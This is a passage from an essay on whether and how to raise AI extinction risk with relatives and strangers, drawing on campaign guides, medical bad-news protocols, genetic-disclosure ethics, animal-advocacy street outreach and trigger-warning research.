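Häggström wants the public to know about the danger, but his experience with friends is some of the better evidence for waiting. When they ask what he has been up to lately, he tells them about his work on AI risk and refuses to make the prospects sound better than he thinks they are. His friends become kinder as his account gets darker. Their kindness annoys him because they don't believe in the danger and seem to be treating his state of mind as the problem. For the same reason, he once agreed to join a panel on AI's "opportunities and fears" only if the organisers changed "fears" to "risks".

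Häggström has tried several responses and is not yet happy with any of them. Changing the subject is the smoothest, but he feels that he is wasting a chance to discuss something tremendously important. If he talks about remedies, his friends ask about China, Trump and market forces, and they usually win the argument because they have no interest in solving the problem. He has also told friends that they are talking past each other, and that everyone faces the same risk and has as much reason as he does to work on it. At least one of those conversations turned sour.

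The advice to wait is harder to apply here because these friends had asked him something. "What have you been up to?" is a question about Häggström, and he answers by talking about the fate of humanity. If every such question counts as an invitation to do that, waiting to be asked rules out almost nothing. It is more sensible to read the question as inviting a sentence or two about his work, including that it worries him, after which the friend can ask for more.

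A reader who has had the same frustrations suggested to Häggström that, from the outside, arguing for AI risk looks much like evangelism. The speaker fears for everyone on Earth, the threat comes from immensely powerful, invisible forces, and the remedy is for the listener to convert. Polite people sympathise with an evangelist without taking the message seriously, and they lose patience if the evangelist persists. The reader also thought that taking concern about AI seriously tends to reorganise everything else a person values, which few people want to happen during a casual conversation.

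Häggström replied that his worries used to have a utopian side but are now quite earthly. He mainly wonders whether he, his loved ones and the rest of the eight billion people alive will survive into the 2030s and 2040s. This is a fair answer to the charge that AI risk is a religion, since events by 2050 will show whether the worst predictions were right. But it doesn't answer the complaint about manners, because a sincere evangelist believes that even more is at stake: eternity. If high stakes entitled the sister to bring up extinction at every family meal, they would also entitle a devout cousin to bring up hell.

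Häggström imagines a religious friend asking his advice about a sibling who, the friend believes, will burn in hell for being in a same-sex relationship. He thinks he could hardly discuss this on the friend's assumptions without sounding condescending, just as his own friends sound condescending to him when they discuss AI on his assumptions.

An earnest warning about AI risk is not necessarily a sermon. The case for AI risk rests on arguments and evidence that outsiders can examine, though this helps only listeners with the time and training to do so. The comparison to preaching also applies less to a first mention than to persistence. Few people mind a friend saying once that she goes to church, but they do mind her asking every week whether they have thought about coming.

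### Starting what one cannot finish

A technical AI safety researcher was at a PauseAI meetup in Britain when a younger member began explaining the danger from AI to a man who had barely heard of it. The researcher had been having such conversations for about five years and mainly felt tired. In a forum post about it, the researcher admits rarely starting these debates in pubs or at parties now.

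The post also describes flying into California beside a woman from Los Angeles. The researcher would tell such a seatmate about work on stopping an untrusted AI from misbehaving, and add that this was difficult. The researcher would not mention that "misbehaving" might include trying to kill everyone, or that the problem might be impossible to solve. This was partly for the woman's sake, because the researcher believed she did not want to hear that they were all going to die, and partly because the researcher wanted a relaxed chat and a nap. The post concedes that such vagueness distorts what the speaker thinks.

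The researcher's main reason for waiting is that a person who makes a bold claim in casual conversation should normally be willing to answer questions about it. It is rude to announce that everyone is going to die and then decline to discuss it. If this were acceptable, people could make startling claims and ignore the objections that others had put effort into. The researcher cites a rule of thumb that an argument needs a claim, a criticism, an answer to the criticism and a criticism of that answer, so a speaker who leaves after the first criticism has completed only half of the argument.

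How much the speaker owes the audience depends on the setting. A conference speaker should be open to questions, while someone posting on a forum owes readers much less because they can vote a bad argument down. People who want others to spend money or other resources owe more, so the sister owes her aunt more if she hopes her aunt will donate to a campaign.

Lack of time for questions is a good reason not to bring up extinction two minutes before a train leaves, but it doesn't apply to a speaker who has the whole weekend. A tired or uncertain speaker can also make a smaller claim, such as "This worries me, and I explain it badly, but I can lend you a book," which leaves her with fewer questions to answer. The researcher thinks books can cover most of the repetitive explaining, and is grateful that newer PauseAI members will do the rest. Even so, if the people who know most are also the most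 tired of explaining, strangers may hear about AI risk mainly from people who know less.

One reader of the post often stays quiet for a different reason. They are around young children or at a very happy occasion, and they do not want to ruin the children's lives or the party. They add that nobody will keep AI safety advocates around if the advocates always spoil the good times. The reader is less sure that children should never hear about AI risk. Their 14-year-old brother had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and been convinced by it but did not seem distressed, which the reader put down to his being religious.

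A wedding is a reason to delay raising AI risk for a few days, but not to wait until someone asks about it. Some families meet only at weddings and holidays, though, and for them delaying can mean never raising it.

### When the listener is right not to be persuaded

Suppose the aunt does listen, and the sister's arguments are very good. Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* explains why the aunt might still be right to ignore them. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around a series of cosmic disasters. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other crackpots. Each seemed to have an overwhelming case, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he could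 not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness, and justifies it with Bayes' rule. In the version of the rule that uses odds, a listener who has heard a convincing argument should update as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of hearing one if it is false)

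If false claims come with equally convincing arguments, hearing a convincing argument should not change the listener's mind at all. Suppose instead that an aunt puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and thinks her niece would sound this convincing 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Her niece is then 1.5 times as likely to sound this convincing if the claim is true, so a long and upsetting conversation should move the aunt only from 1% to about 1.5%.

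Alexander thinks most people need this defence, because without it any politician, swindler or smooth-talking lover could argue them into anything. One of Häggström's readers applied the idea to AI, and wrote that most people are correct to refuse to believe in the risk whatever the speaker says. Another reader had discussed the risk with an open-minded philosophy professor, who took it somewhat seriously but had spent years around students and colleagues trying to convince him of strange things. If a professional judge of arguments holds back, it is hard to blame the aunt for doing the same. The sister may then frighten her without giving her a good reason to believe anything new.

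Alexander gives part of the reply himself. He is glad that some people lack this defence, because he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and publicise the possibility enough for everyone else to consider it. Somebody therefore has to voice strange warnings, but they can do so in print, where people choose what to read.

His solution also works less well for AI than for Velikovsky, whom nearly all the professors rejected. Experts on AI disagree about the danger, so an aunt who defers to them will end up uncertain rather than dismissive. The sister could therefore skip the clever arguments and tell her which experts are worried and which are not, since the aunt can check that for herself.

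She should also watch how her aunt responds. When someone insists on telling Alexander a theory he has no way to judge, he nods, says it makes complete sense, and does not change his mind. If her aunt nods and agrees in the same way and then changes the subject, the aunt has probably heard enough.

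## The case for asking first and going at the listener's pace

On the third view, the sister may bring up AI risk herself, but she should first find out whether her aunt wants to talk about it, and then go at her aunt's pace. This lets the aunt hear about the danger or refuse to. But the aunt may say "go on, then" only to be polite, and she learns something just from being asked.

Advice on how to have such conversations used to be scarce. The forum post *How/when should one introduce AI risk arguments to people* came from someone who had asked around for good guides to raising the subject in person and found none. The poster felt that their talks with co-workers and friends had been "half-baked", and wanted a short, sound argument and some good analogies. The post did not discuss whether the co-workers had wanted to talk about it. Campaign groups have since written guides, and most of these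 also start with how to be believed.

### What campaigners advise

*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, begins with values that the speaker and listener share. Nobody wants cars that blow up or medicines with unexpected side effects, so a speaker can present AI safety as the wish for technology to work as intended. The guide reduces the worry to two claims: many experts believe AIs far smarter and more powerful than people are coming soon, and there is a good chance people won't be able to control them. It recommends mentioning harms that have already happened, such as deepfake fraud. It also suggests that speakers explain how they came to be worried, because people shut down when someone treats them as a "potential convert".

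The speaker should listen before explaining anything. Someone who worries about unemployment may be worried about losing control over their own life, which is close to the fear that humanity will lose control to AI. A shorter guide, the Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, adds that the speaker should let the conversation "breathe". Both guides advise leaving the listener with some hope. The longer one mentions government testing of AI models and that ordinary people can write to their representatives. The sister should check that such examples are still current before using them, since arrangements between governments and AI companies change quickly.

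ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises starting with what AI can already do, moving on to problems people already worry about, and only then explaining the longer-term risk, because a speaker who begins with extinction may sound like someone who has read too much science fiction. It also advises finding out what the listener already knows, comparing AI with the bridges and aircraft that engineers must show to be safe, and ending with concrete next steps. PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points*, written for spokespeople who may address anyone "from a journalist to a neighbour", similarly starts with AI that writes emails and replaces customer service workers, then warns that this is only the beginning.

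Soares objects that there is probably no time to ease people in over many years, from simpler issues up to superintelligence. That is a fair worry about a national campaign, but the sister could go through all three of ControlAI's stages in twenty minutes. (Whether it is honest to start with lesser harms is a separate question.)

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* explains why AI risk is hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. People expect life to go on as normal, have heard many false predictions of the end of the world, and don't like to think about their own deaths. PauseAI asks speakers to be patient with people who laugh or refuse to believe the risk is real, because denial is a natural reaction to bad news, not a sign of stupidity.

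This advice is kind, but it treats disbelief mainly as a way of coping. The aunt may have read that many experts disagree. The same page suggests making the end of the world more personal for somebody who doesn't find it very important: "All the people you care about will die." That is hard to reconcile with going at the listener's pace. If the aunt shrugs, she may mean that she has heard enough, and a speaker who gave this reply would be punishing her for it.

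In *What do I tell the people who I know*, the thread in which someone asked whether it is wrong to "doom speak to strangers", a participant called plex advised showing real interest in whatever the other person knows best. A supermarket worker, for example, once taught plex about logistics and how automation was changing the job. The other person will probably ask about plex's interests eventually. Plex then gives a prepared explanation of about four sentences, lets the other person steer, and answers their questions as accurately as possible. Plex reports that a very good share of people seem to take the concerns seriously by the end, though plex can only judge this from how they behave at the time.

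*Simpler explanations of AGI risk* offers a script for casual conversation. It opens with only two sentences, which say that people are going to make AI smarter than themselves and that by default it will treat them as they have treated the species they accidentally wiped out. According to the script, the speaker may be able to stop there, because some listeners find this intuitive. Otherwise the speaker continues without arguing or sounding condescending, and doesn't seek agreement on the spot, because people change their own minds over time. These reasons concern what persuades people, but the advice would also make the conversation easier on the listener.

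### Permission and persuasion

Neither the Center for AI Safety nor ControlAI tells the speaker to ask whether the listener wants the conversation. Both say to listen first, but mainly so that the speaker can find a way to bring up AI risk. An aunt who tells her niece that she worries about misinformation hasn't agreed to hear about extinction.

*How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* comes closer to seeking permission. It advises speakers to be honest about their reasons, to watch the other person closely, and to "only communicate what they actively want to learn, in the moment." If the conversation goes in circles, they should pause and work out why. But the post assumes that an intelligent person who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone must be missing some facts or inferences, and it ends by urging readers to practise on friends, relatives and Uber drivers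 until they can convince them. A speaker who followed this advice would attend to what the aunt wanted to know next, but might never consider that she had understood the argument and rejected it.

Plex waits for the other person to ask a question, which is a kind of invitation, and reasons that people who never ask are probably not people it would help to convince. But plex also notes that people who have just been listened to are receptive, and that their "memetic filters", the defences that screen new ideas, are lower than normal. Waiting is therefore partly good manners and partly a way to get past those defences.

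PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* is the only campaign guide here that has speakers ask first. It suggests opening with "Can I get you a flyer?" or "Do you want to know more about the dangers of AI?" It advises volunteers to inform people rather than try to persuade them, to keep out of their way, and to accept that more will refuse than agree. It also recommends a sign, so that people who aren't interested can read it and avoid the volunteer.

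Even here, asking is partly a technique. The guide recommends "get you" over "give you" because it sounds more like a favour, and tells volunteers to speak softly and a little sheepishly when they ask a passer-by who looks especially nice. It also warns that mentioning existential risk at the start can put people off. Someone who agrees to hear about "the dangers of AI" may expect to hear about scams, so the volunteer should probably check again before moving on to extinction.

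Two of Häggström's readers disagreed about whether gentler methods differ from arguing. One thought that if the speaker's goal is to get someone to believe in AI risk, asking thoughtful questions is just an indirect way to persuade them, and the listener should be as suspicious of the questions as of an open argument. The other replied that some explanations give people something to think about without trying to defeat anyone.

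Both can be right, depending on what the speaker does when the listener resists. ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* suggests telling people who say there are more immediate problems that AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years, and that none of those other problems will matter if people lose control. This is a reasonable reply to an objection. But a tired aunt might also say "we have more immediate problems" to end the discussion, and the script doesn't cover that case. The sister could ask her which she means.

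### How doctors break bad news

Medicine has a much older literature on telling people things they don't want to hear. Baile, Buckman and colleagues (2000), in *SPIKES—A Six-Step Protocol for Delivering Bad News*, set out a method for doctors who treat cancer. They define bad news as information that "adversely and seriously affects an individual's view of his or her future", and point out that nobody can estimate its impact without knowing what the patient expects. SPIKES is an acronym for the six steps:

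1. **Setting.** The doctor rehearses the conversation, finds a private place, sits down, silences the pager, and lets the patient decide whether to have anyone else there.
2. **Perception.** The doctor asks what the patient already understands, for example why they think they had a scan, and corrects any misunderstanding.
3. **Invitation.** The doctor finds out how much the patient wants to know. Some want every detail, and others want only a sketch of the results and more time on the treatment plan.
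4. **Knowledge.** The doctor warns that bad news is coming, gives it in plain words and small pieces, and checks that the patient is following.
5. **Emotions.** The doctor notices how the patient is reacting, works out why, and acknowledges it. Until the feeling has eased, it is difficult to discuss anything else.
6. **Strategy and summary.** The doctor asks whether the patient is ready to discuss what to do next and, if so, agrees a plan with them.

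The first part of the method follows the rule "before you tell, ask". Baile and colleagues suggest that doctors ask patients, when ordering tests, how much they want to be told about the results. Baile and colleagues also consider avoiding information a valid way to cope. If a patient doesn't want details, they advise the doctor to offer to answer questions later or to speak to a relative or friend instead.

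*Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES* (McCollom and Tsang, 2026) reports that the SPIKES paper is still the most frequently accessed article in its journal, and that others have adapted the protocol for emergency departments, mental health and dementia care. The original evidence was weaker than this influence suggests. Training made doctors more confident, but Baile and colleagues admitted that the protocol was not based entirely on data and that they did not yet know whether patients would find it useful. In *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists*, cancer patients thought it was important for doctors to practise SPIKES, but some worried that following a strict protocol would make the doctor seem more distant, and some had misgivings about the invitation step. It would seem even stranger for a niece to work through the six steps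 from memory.

The sister's position also differs from the doctor's in more basic ways. A patient has come to the doctor for help and usually expects results. The doctor can't withhold them just because they might upset the patient, whereas the sister is free to say nothing. "I'm afraid I have some bad news" would claim too much for a disputed forecast, so she could say that she has been reading something that worries her. Unlike the doctor, she may also be hoping that her listener will join a campaign. If she is, she should say so at some point, since her aunt may want to take that into account.

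The parts that depend on attention to the listener are easier to apply here. The sister can pick a quiet moment with her aunt instead of speaking to the whole table, and talk to the eager cousin separately. She can ask what her aunt has already heard, which matters more now that so many people have seen the headlines. McCollom and Tsang describe a similar change in hospitals, where patients sometimes read upsetting results online before they see the doctor, who then has to start by finding out how they interpreted the results.

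She can also use short sentences and stop talking if her aunt gets upset. This may be harder than it sounds. When Baile and colleagues surveyed people at a meeting of cancer specialists, 52% expected the step about emotions to be the hardest, and 19% expected the invitation to be. The sister has probably never practised either step.

### Asking without giving the news away

A doctor can ask how much a patient wants to know because the patient already knows there was a test. Someone who wants to talk to her aunt about AI risk may have to mention the possibility of bad news to ask whether her aunt wants to hear it. Asking "Would you like to know whether AI might kill us all?" would tell her aunt about the risk before she had a chance to say no.

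The same puzzle comes up in medicine. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* presents Karagianis's argument that nobody can consent to remaining ignorant of a risk without first understanding that there is one. In *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, Berkman describes critics who go further and think the right not to know is incoherent, because people can't make a decision until they know there is something to decide.

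Berkman would avoid the puzzle by telling patients certain genetic findings without asking. He limits this to serious diseases for which the evidence is strong and doctors can prevent or reduce the harm. He says his argument should not be directly applied to conditions like Huntington's disease. By these standards, which resemble the European geneticists', the sister should ask her aunt first.

A closer parallel to the aunt's situation is having isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder, which makes people act out their dreams. In one large study, 73.5% of people with the disorder had developed Parkinson's disease or a related condition after 12 years, and doctors have no proven way to prevent this. A patient who goes to a clinic because he kicks in his sleep may have no idea that the visit could reveal anything so serious.

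Pérez‐Carbonell, Simonet and colleagues (2023) report in *The Views of Patients with Isolated Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Behavior Disorder* that 28 of 31 patients would have liked information about the disorder's implications. Two would not, partly because they felt they could do nothing about the future. Of the 18 whose doctors had told them about the risk, eight remembered the doctor first asking whether they wanted to know more, two said the doctor hadn't asked, and eight couldn't remember. All 31 already knew about the risk and had joined a research project, so they were probably keener on information than most people.

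Other studies differ on how much patients care about being asked. In *The prodromal individuals’ perspective on active recruitment for early detection of α-synucleinopathies*, two-thirds of people with the disorder favoured disclosure if someone first checked that the person wanted to know. *A Narrative Review on Biochemical Markers and Emerging Treatments in Prodromal Synucleinopathies* reports that only 9.9% of patients in another study preferred a doctor to ask before giving a prognosis. The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap. Still, asking takes a few seconds, and it matters a great deal to the minority who would say no.

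Three of Pérez‐Carbonell and colleagues' patients suggested beginning in broad terms and giving more detail as the patient needs it, which partly answers the puzzle. The sister could say, "I've been reading about where AI might be going, and some of it is pretty bleak. Do you want to hear about it, or shall we leave it?" Her aunt would learn that there is bleak news about AI, but not that it concerns extinction. She would then know roughly what she was refusing, which is Davies and Savulescu's standard for an informed refusal.

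Someone asking permission to talk about AI risk should name the subject. If a woman told her aunt, "There's something awful I think you should know, but only if you want to," the aunt would imagine that somebody in the family had cancer. She would be too anxious to say no, so she wouldn't really have a choice about hearing the rest.

The sister could also ask long before she has anything particular to say. When they are talking about the news, she can ask whether her aunt likes to hear about big dangers or prefers to avoid them, much as a doctor asks before the test, though people's answers may change. Or she can ask whether her aunt saw the story in September about the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. The question tells her aunt nothing new if she saw it, and if she didn't, her aunt can ask what happened or let it pass.

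Sometimes even a broad question would be unkind, and the speaker has to guess what the listener wants. Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, would not lie to a dying grandmother who asked whether there is a heaven, but thinks it would be cruel to bring up the subject if she hadn't asked and it wasn't making her decisions or her experience worse. Similarly, he generally prefers openness about AI risk but sees no need to force the subject on people, and would ask himself whether a particular person would want to know. His guess could be wrong, and a speaker who badly wants to talk about AI will be tempted to guess that the listener wants to know.

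### What the speaker owes afterwards

A reader of *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* thought it cruel to tell people about the problem without hinting at anything they could do. The poster agreed that people need some sense of agency, but wanted to keep the request to act separate from the argument. People have a motive not to believe in a danger if they feel that believing in it would oblige them to change their lives. The poster's solution was to add that everyone can help a little, for example by asking for good public policies. PauseAI suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, donating or joining a group.

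Having something to do may also affect whether people want to hear about a risk. Pérez‐Carbonell and colleagues cite a study of 101 people with Parkinson's disease, fewer than half of whom would have liked to know about their risk before the diagnosis. The share rose to 85% if the doctor could also have recommended exercise or diet changes that might have altered the course of the disease. A letter to a politician offers the aunt much less chance of changing the outcome, and the sister shouldn't present it as a treatment.

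In a related dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, one user found posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" very tough emotionally and was using the forum less because of them. The user did not want anyone to censor a realistic assessment, but asked writers to have a good answer to the question of what they wanted readers to do. The user thought Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine met this standard because, though harrowing, it called for particular policies.

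Another user disagreed and cared more about whether the forum helped people know what is true than about how it made them feel. This user thought the two goals usually don't conflict, but that truth should come first when they do. Someone else proposed tags so that overwhelmed readers could hide pessimistic posts, or only those that suggested nothing readers could do. The original user was uneasy about letting people filter out only the bad news about AI, and preferred to rely on authors' restraint.

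The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the original user had already ruled out hiding the truth. They would disagree about a post that was true, frightening and of no practical use. Such a post seems worth publishing on a forum where people come to find out how bad things are. The aunt has not come to her niece for that, so the lack of practical use is a stronger reason not to tell her. But if she asks directly whether anything she does will make a difference, the sister should admit that it will probably make very little, even though a more hopeful answer would be easier to hear.

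The speaker also owes the listener time for questions, including some that come up days later. Plex thanks people for questions that are too hard to answer on the spot and looks into them afterwards, which would give the sister a natural reason to call. The campaigners' guides have less about how the listener feels days later. Unlike a cancer patient, who will usually see the doctor again, the aunt will have no follow-up unless her niece checks on her.

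### A constructed example

The following conversation is invented. The sister is staying with her aunt for the weekend and would like to tell her about AI risk.

1. **Choosing the moment.** The sister waits until Sunday afternoon, when they are alone and in no hurry. If her aunt is tired, or waiting for the results of a medical test, she stops here and leaves it for another visit.

2. **Finding out what her aunt thinks.** She asks what her aunt makes of all the news about AI. If her aunt answers, "I can't bear it, I turn the radio off," she has declined, and they talk about something else. Instead, she says that she uses a chatbot for recipes and that someone at work was going on about a researcher who resigned.

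3. **Asking.** "I've read quite a bit about that, and it worries me. Do you want to hear why, or would you rather have a quiet afternoon?" If her aunt says "maybe later", the sister says that she can ask whenever she likes, and doesn't bring it up again that weekend. Her aunt says, "No, go on."

4. **Saying the main thing once.** "Some of the people building AI think it could get out of control and kill everyone. Plenty of experts think that's far-fetched. I'm more worried than I'd like to be." Then she stops talking. If her aunt says "goodness" and gets up to put the kettle on, the sister lets the subject go.

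5. **Answering questions.** Her aunt asks how likely it is. The sister says that nobody can calculate it, that estimates from well-known people run from almost nothing to very high, and that her own is a guess. She answers this question and not the one she wishes her aunt had asked. When the questions run out, or she notices that she is repeating herself, she stops.

6. **Noticing distress.** Her aunt goes quiet and then mentions her grandchildren. The sister gives no more information. She says that she thinks about them too, and listens. Unless her aunt returns to the subject herself, the discussion of AI ends here for the day.

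7. **Offering something to do.** After a while her aunt asks whether anyone is doing anything about it. The sister tells her that people are working on it, and asks if she would like to know how others can help. If her aunt says no, that is the end of it. If she says yes, the sister suggests writing to her representative, and adds that one letter won't change much and that she needn't write it.

8. **Checking later.** On Wednesday the sister phones about a recipe and asks whether Sunday's conversation was all right. If her aunt has been sleeping badly, they talk about that, and the sister doesn't use the call to add new arguments. If her aunt says she's fine and wants to know how long to leave the dough, the sister tells her.

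## Whether it is like showing distressing material without consent

Most people would think it wrong to show a stranger on a train a photograph of a fatal car crash. An opponent of raising AI risk with people who haven't asked about it could argue that doing so is much the same. A niece who raises it with her aunt is saying something that will upset her aunt, that her aunt has not agreed to hear, and that cannot be taken back. She avoids much of this objection if she asks first, but not if she announces over dinner that everyone may die.

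The argument depends on what is wrong with showing the photograph. There are several possible answers:

- The passenger had no warning.
- They saw it before they could look away, and on a crowded train they may be unable to move.
- The image may come back to them for days.
- The person with the phone never asked whether they wanted to see it, or asked and ignored the answer.
- The person with the phone wanted them to be shocked, perhaps for fun or perhaps to recruit them to a road safety campaign.

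Showing people distressing material without their consent isn't always wrong. Newspapers sometimes print war photographs on the front page, and many readers accept that the public needs to see them. If talking about extinction is like printing these photographs, the similarity shows only that the speaker also needs a good reason.

### What the two have in common

Fewer people are surprised to hear about AI risk now that it is widely known. But people who have heard of it may still be shocked when a relative says she believes it, or when she gives a number. According to Axios, a 10% P(doom), or chance of AI catastrophe, can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft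 has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A niece who says "ten per cent" to sound moderate might frighten her aunt more than she meant to.

A viewer takes in a distressing photograph at once, but a conversation comes one sentence at a time, so an aunt can say "not now" when her niece brings up AI risk, and the niece can stop. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, because "AI might kill everyone" takes about two seconds to say, which is too quick for a listener to interrupt. The aunt can only stop what comes next, such as the arguments and the scenarios.

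Pictures are also more likely to leave a vivid memory. A violent film can cause days of what psychologists call intrusions, unwanted memories that come back by themselves. A spoken claim gives the aunt nothing to picture unless her niece describes how people would die. However, the crash in the photograph is over, while a worry about the next twenty years can return whenever the aunt reads about a new AI model or puts money aside for a grandchild.

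This makes the claim a possible information hazard to the person who learns it. Leaving out technical details doesn't help the aunt, because the main point is what upsets her. If the sister says nothing today, she can still tell her aunt next month, but she can't undo telling her.

A speaker who opens with the risk of human extinction from AI takes away the listener's choice about whether to hear it, just as much as someone who shows her distressing material on a phone without asking. It is worse if she has already said that she doesn't want to hear about AI.

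It is harder to tell when a speaker is using someone's shock. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Jacob Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", because his resignation posts gave no evidence of specific negligence that anyone could correct. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that Coxon wanted to frighten people for its own sake. One test is how the speaker would feel if the listener took the news calmly. A niece who would be relieved is not using her aunt's shock, but one who would be disappointed and try again with a more vivid description probably is.

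### Differences that matter in both directions

Unlike the photograph of a stranger's death, the claim about AI concerns the listener's own life. *Why are people so scared of causing fear*, a forum post, describes an Uber ride on one of the last normal weekends of 2020, when the writer and a friend were discussing the coming pandemic. The friend wanted them to talk more discreetly to avoid scaring the driver, but the writer couldn't see why scaring the driver would be bad. The friend also believed that the virus was deadly, that the driver was in danger like everyone else, and that it was perhaps the passengers' responsibility to say so.

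This is a good reason to treat warnings differently from gruesome pictures. The passenger on the train doesn't need to know about a stranger's crash, but the driver had an interest in knowing about the virus. The driver, though, could act on the warning that same evening, by stocking up on food or staying away from a crowded bar. The aunt can do much less about AI, and the possible death of her grandchildren is likely to upset her more than a picture of somebody she never met. Because the claim is personal, the sister has a better reason to speak, but her aunt also has more to be upset about. This favours speaking only if the aunt gains something from knowing, even if that is just the satisfaction of not having it kept from her.

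The claim is also disputed, whereas the crash certainly happened. The aunt can therefore protect herself more easily by disbelieving the claim, and her niece can truthfully tell her that many experts do. But the dispute also makes a confident announcement harder to excuse, because it may frighten people about something that will never happen.

The comparison is weaker for most listeners, because they have already heard about AI risk in the news and the speaker adds little. It may be stronger for someone who turns the radio off whenever AI comes up, because she tries to avoid the subject and a visiting niece would be raising it in her home.

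### Slaughterhouse footage in the street

Animal advocates have faced these questions in practice, because some of them show slaughterhouse footage to shoppers. The best-known method is the Cube of Truth, which the campaign group Anonymous for the Voiceless has organised since 2016. Volunteers in Guy Fawkes masks stand silently in a square, facing outwards, and hold up signs and screens. According to the group's *Cube of Truth*, a separate outreach team then asks "interested onlookers" questions about what they are watching. The Ecologist's *'Anonymous for the Voiceless'* reports that activists who bully or harass people may not use the group's name.

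Vegan Strategist's *Thoughts on the “Cube of Truth” and Anonymous for the Voiceless* (2018) is a sympathetic blogger's account of a demonstration in Berlin. The blogger heard that outreachers speak only to people who have been watching for a while, and was impressed that most outreachers asked questions and listened. The blogger was more worried about the screens. People walk up without knowing what to expect, sometimes with small children, and may see "blood and gore" without a warning or a chance to refuse.

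An activist from Barcelona replied in the comments that everyone who stops does so voluntarily, and that many people, perhaps most, look away and walk on. A shopper who watches for five minutes has chosen to, but nobody chooses the first glimpse, which the activist admitted is supposed to stop people in their tracks. The activist thought milder images would be far less effective with busy Saturday afternoon shoppers. The masks also keep people watching. An organiser in Sydney said in the Taipei Times (2017) that bystanders look at the screens for longer when they don't feel stared at.

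If a child under about 12 came up to the screens, the Sydney organisers told the child to find a parent first, and they led away children who were watching alone. The police had asked them to tilt the screen if young children approached. One man still pushed through the crowd and shouted that his kids could be seeing it. An organiser answered that children in a public place are under their parents' supervision. The other organiser thought that schools should show children where meat comes from, because "you're lying to them when you're not showing them." Some people who warn about AI make a similar argument against staying silent about its risks.

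The rule about approaching only those who stop is a good one for conversations about AI, but it is harder to follow than it sounds. The sister could leave a book on the kitchen table and wait for her aunt to pick it up, but if the book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, her aunt will see the claim on the cover before she decides whether to open it.

The blogger did not want to ban upsetting footage, but preferred scenes such as a cow running after her calves as they are taken away, which are less likely to traumatise anyone but may stay in the mind for a long time. This suggests that material can have a lasting effect without being gory, which is relevant to spoken warnings. Another commenter, who was not vegan, objected even to the cow footage. The *New York Post* had published a version with a caption saying that the calves were on their way to slaughter, but the commenter thought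 it more likely that the farmer was just moving them. People can therefore dispute what footage proves, just as they can dispute what a forecast proves.

Researchers have studied people who watch such films, mostly to find out whether they then eat less meat. Faunalytics' *Can Informative Videos Reduce Meat Consumption?* describes an experiment that began with 1,149 business students, who watched 16 minutes of either a film about fungi or *Dominion*, a documentary about animal farming. The *Dominion* viewers reported a lot of sadness and disgust. The share choosing a meal with meat from a café menu fell by 27% immediately after the film and was still 13.5% lower after a week.

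Other trials found smaller effects or none. More than 3,000 people on 35 American campuses took part in the trial in Faunalytics' *How Does Video Outreach Impact Pork Consumption?* RIAAK's account, under the same title, reports that 37% to 38% of those who watched a video about pigs said they had eaten no pork in the last month, compared with 33% of the control group. In the three experiments in The Humane League's *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Meat and Animal-Product Consumption*, another film made more people intend to eat fewer animal products but didn't change what people said they ate, even among those who seemed likely to be receptive.

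These results don't settle whether street screenings wrong anyone. The participants had agreed to take part in research, so their reactions are a poor guide to those of a father out shopping with his children. In the *Dominion* experiment, shame was the only measured emotion significantly linked to choosing a meal without meat. Sadness and disgust were common but did not predict that choice. Activists who think horror is what changes people may therefore be wrong, though a correlation can't show what caused the change. The link with shame also limits what AI campaigners can learn from slaughterhouse footage, because a meat eater may feel responsible for what is on the screen, whereas the aunt has done nothing to be ashamed of.

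### What a warning does for the listener

If distressing material is a problem because it takes people by surprise, the obvious solution is a content warning, which lets them prepare or decline. Teachers and social media companies already use these warnings widely. *Trigger warnings in medical student education*, a review of the research, found no agreement on which topics need one, but some authors had proposed including death.

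*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies. In most of them, researchers randomly gave some participants a warning and others none, then measured their reactions in the same session, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*. The table below takes the number of studies for each outcome from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*. The effect sizes come from a 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, so 0 means the warning made no difference.

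| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material and had no measurable benefit afterwards. If anxiety follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means the average person who got a warning was more anxious than about two-thirds of those who did not. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be quite small. People were about as likely to look at the material with a warning as without one.

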